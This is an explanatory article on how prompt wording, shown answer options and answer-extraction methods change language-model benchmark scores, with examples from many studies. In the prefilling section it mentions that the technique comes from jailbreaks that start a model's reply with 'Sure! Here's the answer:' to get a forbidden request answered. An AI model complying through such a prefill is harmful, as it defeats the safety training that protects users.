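# How instructions, answer options and answer extraction change language model test results

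## The same question asked in two ways

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage each model gets right. That percentage depends partly on the model, but also on how the tester words the questions, whether the tester shows a list of possible answers, and how the tester turns the model's output into a mark. These choices can change how models rank. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the same questions with and without answer options, and several models changed places in the ranking.

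*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) shows one school science question with and without answer options: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The model has to write "energy" when it is given only the question, and pick B when it is also given four options (fuel, energy, matter, electricity).

Only the second prompt contains the word "energy". The model answers the first prompt with a word or a sentence and the second with a letter, so the marking rule has to change too. Anyone can check a letter against a key, but a person marking free text has to decide whether "thermal energy" or "energy transfer" is close enough.

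Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a less clear-cut case in *The Benchmark Illusion*, a study of pruning, which deletes part of a model's internal numbers so that it takes less computing to run. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a passage and the question "When were the Azores discovered?", with an instruction to answer in a few words. The intact model wrote "Around 1427", which was the reference answer. The pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Their marking rule looked for the reference answer inside the reply, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so the second reply scored zero. Yet when they gave the pruned model four candidate answers to compare, it assigned the highest probability to the right one. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning made the model rank the answer lower but did not erase it. That may be so, but 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's reply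 was true, only less precise than the reference, and a more lenient marking rule might have accepted it.

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026), a study of questions about videos, shows how much scores can depend on the grader. On the benchmark NExT-QA, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 86.7% with options. Without options, two other models graded its free replies, and a reply counted as right if it earned at least 80 points out of 100. The same replies scored 63.2% under one grader and 54.0% under the other. On a second benchmark, EgoSchema, the first grader gave the lower score (22.6%, against 30.2%), so neither was consistently stricter. Marking can also affect multiple-choice scores, since the official EgoSchema scoring program accepts only a bare letter and fails a model that writes the correct option out in a sentence.

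### Open and closed tasks

In an open task, or guessing, the model answers in its own words, while in a closed task, or labelling, it selects one of the answers the tester supplies. "Guessing" here means proposing an answer that nobody has shown you, as with a riddle, so a model that writes "energy" with near certainty is still guessing. This is different from picking at random, which matters mainly in closed tasks, where a model that knows nothing will still pick the right option some of the time.

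Chandak and colleagues define the distinction formally. Every question Q has a set of correct answers, usually a large one, since people can phrase the same point in many ways. In an open task, the model receives only Q, and the marker must decide whether its response belongs to that set. In a closed task, the model receives Q with one correct answer and several wrong ones, called distractors, and only that correct answer counts. This makes marking easy, but it also puts the right answer in the prompt, so the model has to pick out the correct answer instead of generating one.

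Options also indicate what kind of answer the tester wants. Human annotators working with Chandak and colleagues reviewed questions from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and kept those that were specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer. Fewer than half of the questions met both criteria.

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses two prompts to ask for the single emotion a text expresses, one of which lists seven emotions to choose from. Without the list, models often replied with words that the scoring program could not match to any category. Some were plausible near-synonyms, as "fury" would be for "anger", while other replies ignored the requested format. An unmatched reply could therefore come from misreading the text or from using a different word than the tester's label. Listing the labels mostly removes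 the second problem.

The open-closed gap is accuracy on the closed version of a set of questions minus accuracy on the open version. It is usually positive. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports average gaps on questions about the news that range from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 21 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. The gap can be negative. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a small Gemma model judged how urgently patients needed care, and was right 71.7% of the time in free text but only 55.0% when it chose a lettered option. Reshuffling which letter stood for which level of urgency raised the closed score to 69.8%, so the layout of the options caused most of the shortfall.

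An average gap can also hide differences in both directions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of listening comprehension, compares the two formats item by item. Models passed both versions in 21% of cases and failed both in 15%. They passed only with options in 19% and only without them in 6%. The remaining 39% or so earned partial credit for the open reply. The net difference is 13 points, but the two formats gave opposite results in a quarter of all cases. On one item, all five models answered correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

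### How a model arrives at a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the model computes an internal state for every token of the prompt, layer by layer, and produces its answer from the state at the last position. The output at that position is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary (about 152,000 for Qwen3-8B). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

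A tester can use those probabilities in more than one way. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, work with puzzles like this: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? In the open version the model writes a reply. In the closed version the researchers compare the probability of the correct answer, $1.50, with that of the tempting wrong one, and ignore everything else the model might have written. The distribution is the same both times. But a model can rank $1.50 above $3 and still be most inclined to write some third thing, and then it passes the closed version and fails the open one. (There are several ways of reading an answer out of the distribution, and they do not always agree.)

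How a model responds to a question also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as in an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model has had further training, first on example dialogues and then on human or AI preferences between replies, so it responds to requests. A reasoning model has learned to write out its working before it answers.

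*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models that includes a base model and two versions developed from it, Think and Instruct. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the smaller models in the family were trained. The base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Think was trained to reason, and Instruct was developed from an early stage of Think using examples with the working removed. Testers can also make Think answer without working by starting its reply with an empty working section, so they can test the same model both ways.

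A reasoning model that sees the answer options can test them before choosing one. Studies disagree on whether this helps. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found that large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to do far better than they did in free text. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found the reverse on puzzles about what characters believe. Reasoning models improved when the options were removed, while Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510.

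### Chance level and its correction

Some of the open-closed gap is luck. The chance level is the accuracy that random picking would produce on average, 1/n for a question with n options. The usual correction starts from a crude picture of the test-taker. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy p is then k + (1 − k)/n, and rearranging gives

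k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A model with an accuracy of 0.80 on four-option questions has k = (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.73. A model at chance level gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. If the number of options varies, testers can apply the formula to each question separately, as *MuseBench* (2026) does. A right answer then scores 1, and a wrong answer scores −1/3 with four options or −1/9 with ten.

The correction is much older than language models. Schools divided the number of wrong answers by n − 1 and subtracted the result from the number of right answers, as Frary (1988) describes in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. If nobody leaves a blank, this is the same formula multiplied by the number of questions, and it doesn't change the ranking of the test-takers. Frary thought "correction for guessing" was a bad name, because the corrected scores do not approximate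 what people would have scored if they had not guessed. He also called it simplistic to assume, as the formula does, that people either know an answer or pick blindly among all the options. Partial knowledge still raises the corrected score. For example, a student might know none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but be able to rule out one wrong option on each. By picking among the remaining three, the student would get about 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. The ability to recognise an answer one could not have produced also raises the score, and Frary warns against reading the corrected score as what the student would get on a fill-in-the-blank test.

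Language models can score much lower on the same questions when the answer options are hidden. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a set of 670 atmospheric science problems with four options each. It scored 80.1%, or 73.5% after correcting for guessing. They then hid the options and had the model write a program to compute each answer. It scored 49.6% when they allowed an error of 5%, and 53.0% when they allowed 20%. Lucky guesses therefore explain fewer than 7 of the 27 points between the uncorrected score with options and the higher score without them. Faulty questions explain some more. An audit flagged the answer keys of 19 of the 67 templates used to create the problems, and removing those templates reduced the corrected gap across the models tested from 20 to 39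 points to 12 to 27 points. Having to write code probably explains little of the gap for strong models, which did about equally well in code and in prose on a separate set of problems.

### An ability is not a score

When a gap that large remains, nobody can say which score is right without first saying what the test is supposed to measure. An ability can't be observed directly, so a benchmark has to use a task that stands in for it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim about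 the phenomenon. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, 40.0% used multiple choice, and 46.4% used free response. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting benchmark results as though they were the ability itself.

Psychologists have met this problem when testing children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank use the term "task demand" for a difficulty that comes from how a test works rather than from the ability it is meant to measure. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Chaz Firestone with a related distinction between performance (what a person or machine does on a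 task) and competence (what it is capable of).

A model can fail a question because of task demands even if it has the knowledge the question was meant to test, and it can choose the right option without that knowledge. Which ability matters also depends on how the model will be used. Software that sorts patients into four levels of urgency performs a closed task, but a general chatbot mostly does other work. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something already provided.

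### Four explanations of the gap

One explanation for the difference is that the options give answers away. A model can eliminate, work backwards or spot the odd one out, which makes the closed score too high. Another is that composing a reply adds demands of its own, so the open score understates what the model knows. Hu and Frank defend this view for smaller models in particular. A third is that testers' vague prompts and faulty scoring can distort either score. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines such failures where a scorer considers only a fixed set of options. The last is that choosing and producing an answer are separate abilities, in which case both scores can be right. Balepur and colleagues argue that the two abilities are separate in models, and *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that psycholinguists generally hold the same view of understanding and speaking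 in people.

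## How an answer is read out of a language model

Suppose a tester asks a model to name the largest organ of the body and has two options in mind, "skin" and "the liver". The model's most probable first token is "the", with a probability of 0.30, while "skin" has 0.10. After "the", the probability is 0.50 for "skin" and 0.30 for "liver". With these invented numbers, some common scoring methods would mark the model right and others would mark it wrong.

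Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so here it produces "the skin". A program that accepts only the exact text "skin" marks this wrong, while a grader who judges by meaning marks it right. Other methods generate no text and use the probabilities directly.

### String scoring

String scoring ranks the answer options by the probability the model assigns to each option's full text after the question. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, traces the method to the developers of GPT-3, who got much better results with it than with lettered options. The tester writes the question followed by "Answer:" and then adds each option in turn. The prompt never lists the options together, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense.

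The score of an option a, made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, after a question q is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. In the example, "skin" gets 0.10 and "the liver" gets 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so string scoring picks "skin".

Each further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long options tend to lose. A common remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens:

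score(a) = log P(a | q) / n

This average, converted back to a probability, is 0.10 for "skin" and 0.30 for "the liver", so the method now picks the wrong answer. It assumes that length was the only reason the longer option had a lower probability.

EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the result also depends on how a model splits words into tokens. If a second model gave both options the same total probabilities as the first but split "skin" into two tokens, its average for "skin" would be the square root of 0.10, about 0.32, and "skin" would win. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, maintains the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used test program that therefore divides by the number of bytes rather than tokens. In plain English text, the number of bytes equals the number of characters. The program reports accuracy without this correction as "acc" and with it as "acc_norm".

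A different correction allows for the fact that some phrases are common whatever the question. The tester measures each option's probability after a neutral prompt u, such as "Answer:" alone, and subtracts:

score(a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a | u)

The method picks the option whose probability the question raised by the largest factor. In the example, suppose the neutral prompt gives "skin" a probability of 0.002 and "the liver" 0.001. The question has then made "skin" 50 times as probable and "the liver" 90 times as probable, so the method picks "the liver". If we swap these two probabilities, it picks "skin".

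| Method | Score of "skin" | Score of "the liver" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log probability | −2.30 | −2.41 | "skin" |
| Average per token | −2.30 | −1.20 | "the liver" |
| Average per character | −0.58 | −0.27 | "the liver" |
| Corrected for priors of 0.002 and 0.001 | 3.91 | 4.50 | "the liver" |
| Greedy decoding, exact match with "skin" | – | – | writes "the skin", marked wrong |
| Greedy decoding, answer matching | – | – | writes "the skin", marked right |

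Gu and colleagues compared these corrections on 15 base models and ten benchmarks, and recommended different ones for different benchmarks. They recommend correcting for an answer's prior probability where right answers tend to be unexpected phrases, and mostly dividing by the number of characters elsewhere. On BoolQ, whose only answers are "yes" and "no", dividing by characters slightly helped some models because "yes" is one letter longer. They chose partly by which correction gave the highest scores, which is a sensible way to get the most out of a model but doesn't prove that the chosen correction measures knowledge best. String scoring is still in use. For example, *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) follows the OLMES advice and scores the text of the options with a length correction.

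### How wordings of one answer compete

In the toy example, string scoring understates skin's lead because it counts only the 0.10 probability of the listed wording, "skin". The wording "the skin" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, which brings the total for skin to 0.25, compared with 0.09 for "the liver".

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a reasonable answer but not one of the options. Because probabilities sum to one, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", the correct option, and "puddle" can get a higher probability.

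Holtzman and colleagues' remedy was the correction for the prior, with a neutral prompt taken from the task (for a question about causes, the word "because"). They tested it on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It gave the best or joint best score on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on the model. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% with summed probability, 43.8% with the token average and 58.0% with the correction. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the correction did worst, with the same three methods scoring 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. The researchers suspect that HellaSwag mostly tests whether an ending is coherent in itself, and that the correction partly cancels this out.

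Holtzman and colleagues reversed the sentences to check whether competition between wordings was the cause. The original test compared "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed test, they put each reason first and measured the probability of "the bar closed". The scored text was then the same for both options, so their wordings could not compete. All the scoring methods gave identical results, and they concluded that competition is the main cause of the lower scores without the correction. But the identical results are weak evidence for this, because two options with the same scored text also have the same length and the same prior. A better test is whether results with plain summed probability improve when the sentences are reversed. They improved for four of the eight model sizes, got worse for three and stayed the same for one.

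Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. Add up the probabilities of the listed options and call the sum M. The remainder, 1 − M, is all that other wordings could possibly hold. If it is smaller than the lead of the top option over the runner-up, no regrouping of synonyms can change the winner:

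1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option)

With probabilities of 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the remainder (0.10) is smaller than the lead (0.20), so the choice is safe. In the skin example, the remainder (0.81) is larger than the lead (0.01), so the choice is not safe.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that showing the options in the prompt reduces the probability left outside them. When instruction-tuned models also saw two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions. Showing the options did not always improve accuracy. Some base models, including OPT 30B, put far more probability on the listed options but chose the right one less often. For models that did benefit from seeing the options, correcting for the prior generally lowered accuracy. The correction is therefore better suited to the older set-up, where the prompt does not show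 the options, than to current chat models.

### Label scoring

Once the options are in the prompt, the tester can give them letters and compare only the probabilities of the letters. With "A. skin" and "B. the liver" on display, the method picks whichever label l has the highest

P(l | q, all options)

as the next token. The length and rarity of the options no longer distort the comparison. The original program for MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, works this way.

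Label scoring assumes that the model can connect a letter with the text beside it, which weak base models often cannot do. Gu and colleagues ran both label and string scoring on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest of their 15 models scored near chance with label scoring and above chance with string scoring. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with label scoring and 69.0% with string scoring. Another model, OLMo-7B-0424, learned the label format during training. Its label score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, and later overtook its string score. OLMES therefore runs both methods and reports the higher result.

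Spacing matters too, because most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. OLMES puts a space before each answer label, so that the letter in the list is the same token as the letter the model has to produce.

The method also assumes that the model would start its reply with the letter. Base models that have just seen five worked examples usually do, but chat models have learned to write sentences and may start with another word.

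### When the first token and the reply disagree

A chat model might reply "A possible answer could be C". Label scoring uses only the first token, "A", and so records the wrong choice. The toy example has the same problem, because "the" is the first word of the option "the liver", but the model is more likely to continue it with "skin". In other replies, such as "Sure" or "I believe the answer is A", the first token is not a label. The scoring program then compares the probabilities of four letters, even though the model was not going to start its reply with any of them.

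In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a chat model's most probable answer label differs from the option chosen in its written reply. They gave six models 414 survey questions on public issues, in ten different option orders. The label and the reply disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and in 13.3% for the much larger Llama 2 70B. To identify the option chosen in each reply, they trained a classifier that was right 99% of the time on test replies, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

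Refusals caused part of the mismatch, because a model that declines to answer in writing still has a most probable letter. This also happened on factual tests. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject completely when graded on its written replies. Whether that score is wrong depends on the purpose of the test, since a user would have received no answer.

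Across all of MMLU, the answers read from Llama 2 7B's replies and from its first token disagreed on 51.4% of questions, yet the scores were only six points apart (41.0% for the replies and 34.9% for the first token). Many disagreements must have been between two wrong answers or have cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have missed most of them.

Stricter instructions helped most of the models, but an example of the desired format could skew first-token results. When the prompt included a dummy question with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time under first-token scoring, while its written replies were spread more evenly. A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written reply. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter it chose was the third token.

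These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The same cause still affects any chat model that begins its answer with a phrase, as tests of somewhat newer models show.

### Prefilling

If a model starts its reply with the wrong words, the tester can write the first words for it. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then applied label scoring as usual. The model continues from these words as if it had generated them. The researchers borrowed the idea from attacks on safety training, in which a user gets a model to comply with a forbidden request by starting its reply with something like "Sure! Here's the answer:".

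They tried this on eight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and on 14 benchmarks. The average gain over plain label scoring ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. They also checked how often a valid letter was the most probable of all tokens, and not just the best of the four. The results on MMLU show how differently models behave:

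| Model | Valid letter comes first, without and with prefilling | Label score, without and with prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 99.2% | 33.9% → 72.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% |

Without help, Llama and Phi-4 rarely began an answer with a letter, but their rankings of the four letters were still quite accurate. Gemma 2 always began with "The", and its ranking was little better than chance. The share of valid first tokens alone therefore does not show how far off a label score is.

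Instructing Gemma 2 to answer only with one of the options raised its score to 70.2%, so most of its gain did not require prefilling. The same instruction lowered Mistral Nemo 12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%, whereas prefilling raised it slightly, to 66.0%. Ten opening phrases gave broadly similar results.

Cappelletti and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across all models and datasets, but their results include exceptions. Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral choices. They also seem to have swapped the scores of Zephyr 7B and Phi-4 on three benchmarks in their table. On the reading test RACE, for instance, each model's scores with ten phrases vary by less than a point, yet its listed score with the standard phrase, one of the ten, is about 14 points from their average. The gains for those two models are therefore uncertain.

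On most benchmarks, prefilling did about as well as letting the models write freely and having a second model identify the chosen option. It did worse on MathQA and ARC-Challenge, where working through the problem helps and a reply that starts with "my answer is" leaves no room to do so. The method also requires setting the start of the reply and reading the token probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models do not always allow.

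### Searching a written reply

When a model reasons before it answers, the tester has to let it finish and then find the answer in the text. Testers usually do this with a regular expression, a search pattern such as "answer is" followed by a letter. This works only if the model states its choice in a form the programmer expected.

*ABCD* (2026) describes the patterns for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The first looks for "answer is" and a letter from A to J. If the earlier patterns fail, the last one takes the final standalone capital letter in that range. "A" and "I" are also English words, so a reply that ends with "I cannot tell" would count as option I under this rule. The first pattern matched over 95% of replies from most models but only about 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models, whose replies more often went to the later patterns.

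Failures can be far more common. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often the patterns found no answer. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 1.3% for Gemma 3 27B and 47.4% for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. Larger models usually did better, but on the science test GPQA, Apertus 70B failed 21.2% of the time and Apertus 8B only 4.9%. If failures count as wrong answers, differences like these directly affect the ranking.

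Some testers deliberately count extraction failures as wrong answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) does so on the grounds that a missing answer partly reflects poor instruction following. This is defensible if the program finds the answers that are there, which the study checked for its Korean questions. After the search rules were improved, the failure rate was below 15% for every model. A manual check of 160 remaining failures found irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer at all.

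Another approach is to report both a strict and a lenient score. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of knowledge in many languages, requires the answer letter between two tags. The strict score accepts only this format. The lenient score also accepts a letter with extra text inside the tags, then a bare letter, then a letter followed by punctuation and text, and finally a phrase such as "the answer is B". The difference between the two scores is the number of points lost to bad formatting.

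More lenient extraction rules find more answers, but they also find wrong ones. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows several rules extracting different answers from the same reasoning model output. One rule took an answer from the model's working and missed the final statement. Another took the letter C from a unit of measurement in an option's text.

A language model can extract the answer instead. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first searches the reply with five patterns, then has GPT-4o mini read the question and the reply and return the letter of the chosen option. If GPT-4o mini returns a letter, it overrides the patterns' result. GPT-4o mini only has to report which option the tested model chose, and the program then compares that letter with the answer key.

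### Answer matching

Answer matching is used when a question has no answer options and so no letter to extract. A second model receives the question, a reference answer and the free reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. If the reference is "skin", it would accept "the skin" and ideally also "your skin, by weight and area". *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 this way on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last category separates declining to answer from answering wrongly, which label scoring cannot do.

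The method assumes that the reference is right, that the question is specific enough to have one answer, and that the second model can match paraphrases to the reference without accepting answers that are close but wrong. This task is easier than judging without a reference, where the second model has to supply the correct answer itself.

### Five methods on the same questions

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*. Their material came from an earlier experiment with human participants and covered coherence, humour, deceit, irony, indirect speech, metaphor and conversational maxims (the unspoken rules people follow in conversation). Most of these seven phenomena are forms of non-literal language, and each had 20 to 40 short scenes with two, four or five possible interpretations.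 The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, text-davinci-002, Llama 2 7B and FLAN-T5-XL, and read out each model's answers in five ways.

- **Free generation.** The model wrote up to 50 tokens, and the researchers decided by hand whether the reply expressed the intended interpretation.
- **String scoring.** They computed the plain probability of each option, two length-corrected versions and two versions corrected for the option's prior.
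- **Label scoring.** All the options appeared with labels, and the researchers compared the labels' probabilities, with and without correction for the prior.
- **Rating.** The model rated each option separately on a five-point scale, for instance of how plausible it was. The score was the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities.
- **Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The option whose embedding was closest to that of the prompt won.

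Label scoring was the most accurate method for three of the four models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free generation worked best and gave the highest accuracy of any combination in the study, and even string scoring beat label scoring. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that this model's further training on human feedback made its written replies more coherent and may have made its probabilities less reliable. Llama 2 7B did poorly, especially with free generation and string scoring. For text-davinci-002, string scoring, label scoring and free generation were each the best method for some phenomena.

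No method was best for every model, and the choice seemed to matter most for the weaker ones. Embeddings generally did worse, and the researchers advise against ratings, which took more computation and brought no clear benefit. They also worry that having so many methods lets even well-meaning researchers settle on whichever gives the result they hoped for. The study is small, covers only English, and used models that are now old, but its result for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct fits the MMLU comparisons above, in which written replies gave several chat models higher scores than first tokens.

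### One benchmark, three programs

Differences of this kind caused public confusion in 2023, when users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the software used to run the test. Three such programs were in circulation, and all of them used the same questions with five worked examples in the prompt.

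The original program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four letters. HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, had the model write its answer and accepted only the right letter. If the most probable token was another word, the model got no credit, even if the right letter ranked highest among the four. The version of EleutherAI's harness used for the leaderboard showed the lettered options, then scored each option's letter and full text together, for instance "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

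| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA 65B scored higher than Falcon 40B in two programs and lower in the third. The first two programs gave similar scores, so with five examples to follow, the models must almost always have answered with a letter. Scoring the full text lowered the strongest model's score by 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX's from near chance to 0.333, much as string scoring helped the weak models in the OLMES tests. The scoring rule may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts also differed slightly. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject. EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote the harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began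 to recalculate the leaderboard.

Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, 60.2% from string scoring and 78.6% from label scoring, both with 25 worked examples.

Current software makes the choice more visible but leaves it to the tester. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Prompt Formats*, testers can run the same dataset in four ways by adding a suffix to the task's name. "mcqa" shows lettered options and scores the labels, and "cloze" hides the options and scores their text. "generate" shows the options and has the model write a sentence ending in a letter. "cot" asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer without showing the options, which turns a closed task into an open one.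 Another setting lets the tester prefill the reply.

Scoring rules vary just as much. lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* lists "acc" and "acc_norm" as the defaults for multiple-choice tasks and the correction for the prior as an optional addition. The two defaults always agree for single-letter labels, because the labels are equally long. In the "cloze" format they can lead to different answers, as they do for "skin" and "the liver". Tasks in which the model writes its answer have no default metric, so the tester has to choose one. The tester can also run both a strict and a flexible search on the same replies and report both scores.

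## The view that answer options inflate scores

Several research groups argue that a model's closed score overstates its ability, because the options help it with questions it could not answer without them. Chandak and colleagues made the general argument and tested it on widely used benchmarks. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown measured the effect in 27 models.

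### Why choosing should be easier than producing

Chandak and colleagues describe an open task as one in which the model must produce one of the correct answers from among all possible replies. In a closed task, the model only has to tell one correct answer from the incorrect options.

The argument that the closed task is easier uses three imaginary machines that never make mistakes. A chooser picks the right answer from any list that contains one. A checker decides whether any single answer is right. A producer writes a right answer from the question alone. The checker could do the chooser's job by checking the options one at a time, but the chooser relies on one of the options being right, so it could not decide whether a single answer is right.

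If a question has only one right answer, a model that can produce it can also check any proposed answer by comparing the two. A model that can only check answers would have to go through the candidates to find the right one, and there may be many. A question whose answer is a three-digit number has 900 candidates, but a list of four options leaves only four to check.

However, producing a right answer gets easier as A grows. A checker that tried replies at random would need |S|/|A| attempts on average to find a right one. For some tasks, producing an answer is even easier than checking one. It is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one more links, but it can be hard to tell whether two large networks drawn by someone else differ in structure. The argument therefore applies best to questions with one right answer.

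It also doesn't show how much easier choosing is for real models. Chandak and colleagues tested this with Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was much higher when the models chose from a list than when they judged each option separately or wrote their own answers. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have almost mastered both benchmarks when they chose from a list, but even the 32-billion-parameter models reached only about 60% when they wrote their own answers.

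### What a model can get from the options

Eliminating wrong options takes some knowledge, but less than producing the answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the questions in a school science test and had models reason about the options alone. One model rejected an option because it had spiders eating grass and rabbits eating mice.

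A model can also work backwards from the answer options. If the options for solving x³ − 2x = 21 are 2, 3, 4 and 5, it can try each number and find that 3 works (27 − 6 = 21) without knowing how to solve a cubic equation.

A model can choose the right option even after a faulty calculation. If it wrongly calculates 41, it can still pick the correct answer, 42, when the other options are 12, 27 and 90. If no option is close, the mismatch is a sign of a mistake. Chandak and colleagues give an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands reversibly at constant temperature. Without options, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. The right answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. None of the ten options is 2.89 J/K, so a model given the options has evidence that this answer is wrong. Chandak and colleagues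 found that models typically solve such a problem as if it were open-ended, then start over or check the options one by one if their answer is not listed.

A test-taker could also guess the answer to the entropy question without knowing physics, because the right option is just "0" and the other nine end in "J/K". In a biology question from the same benchmark, the right option is far longer than the other nine.

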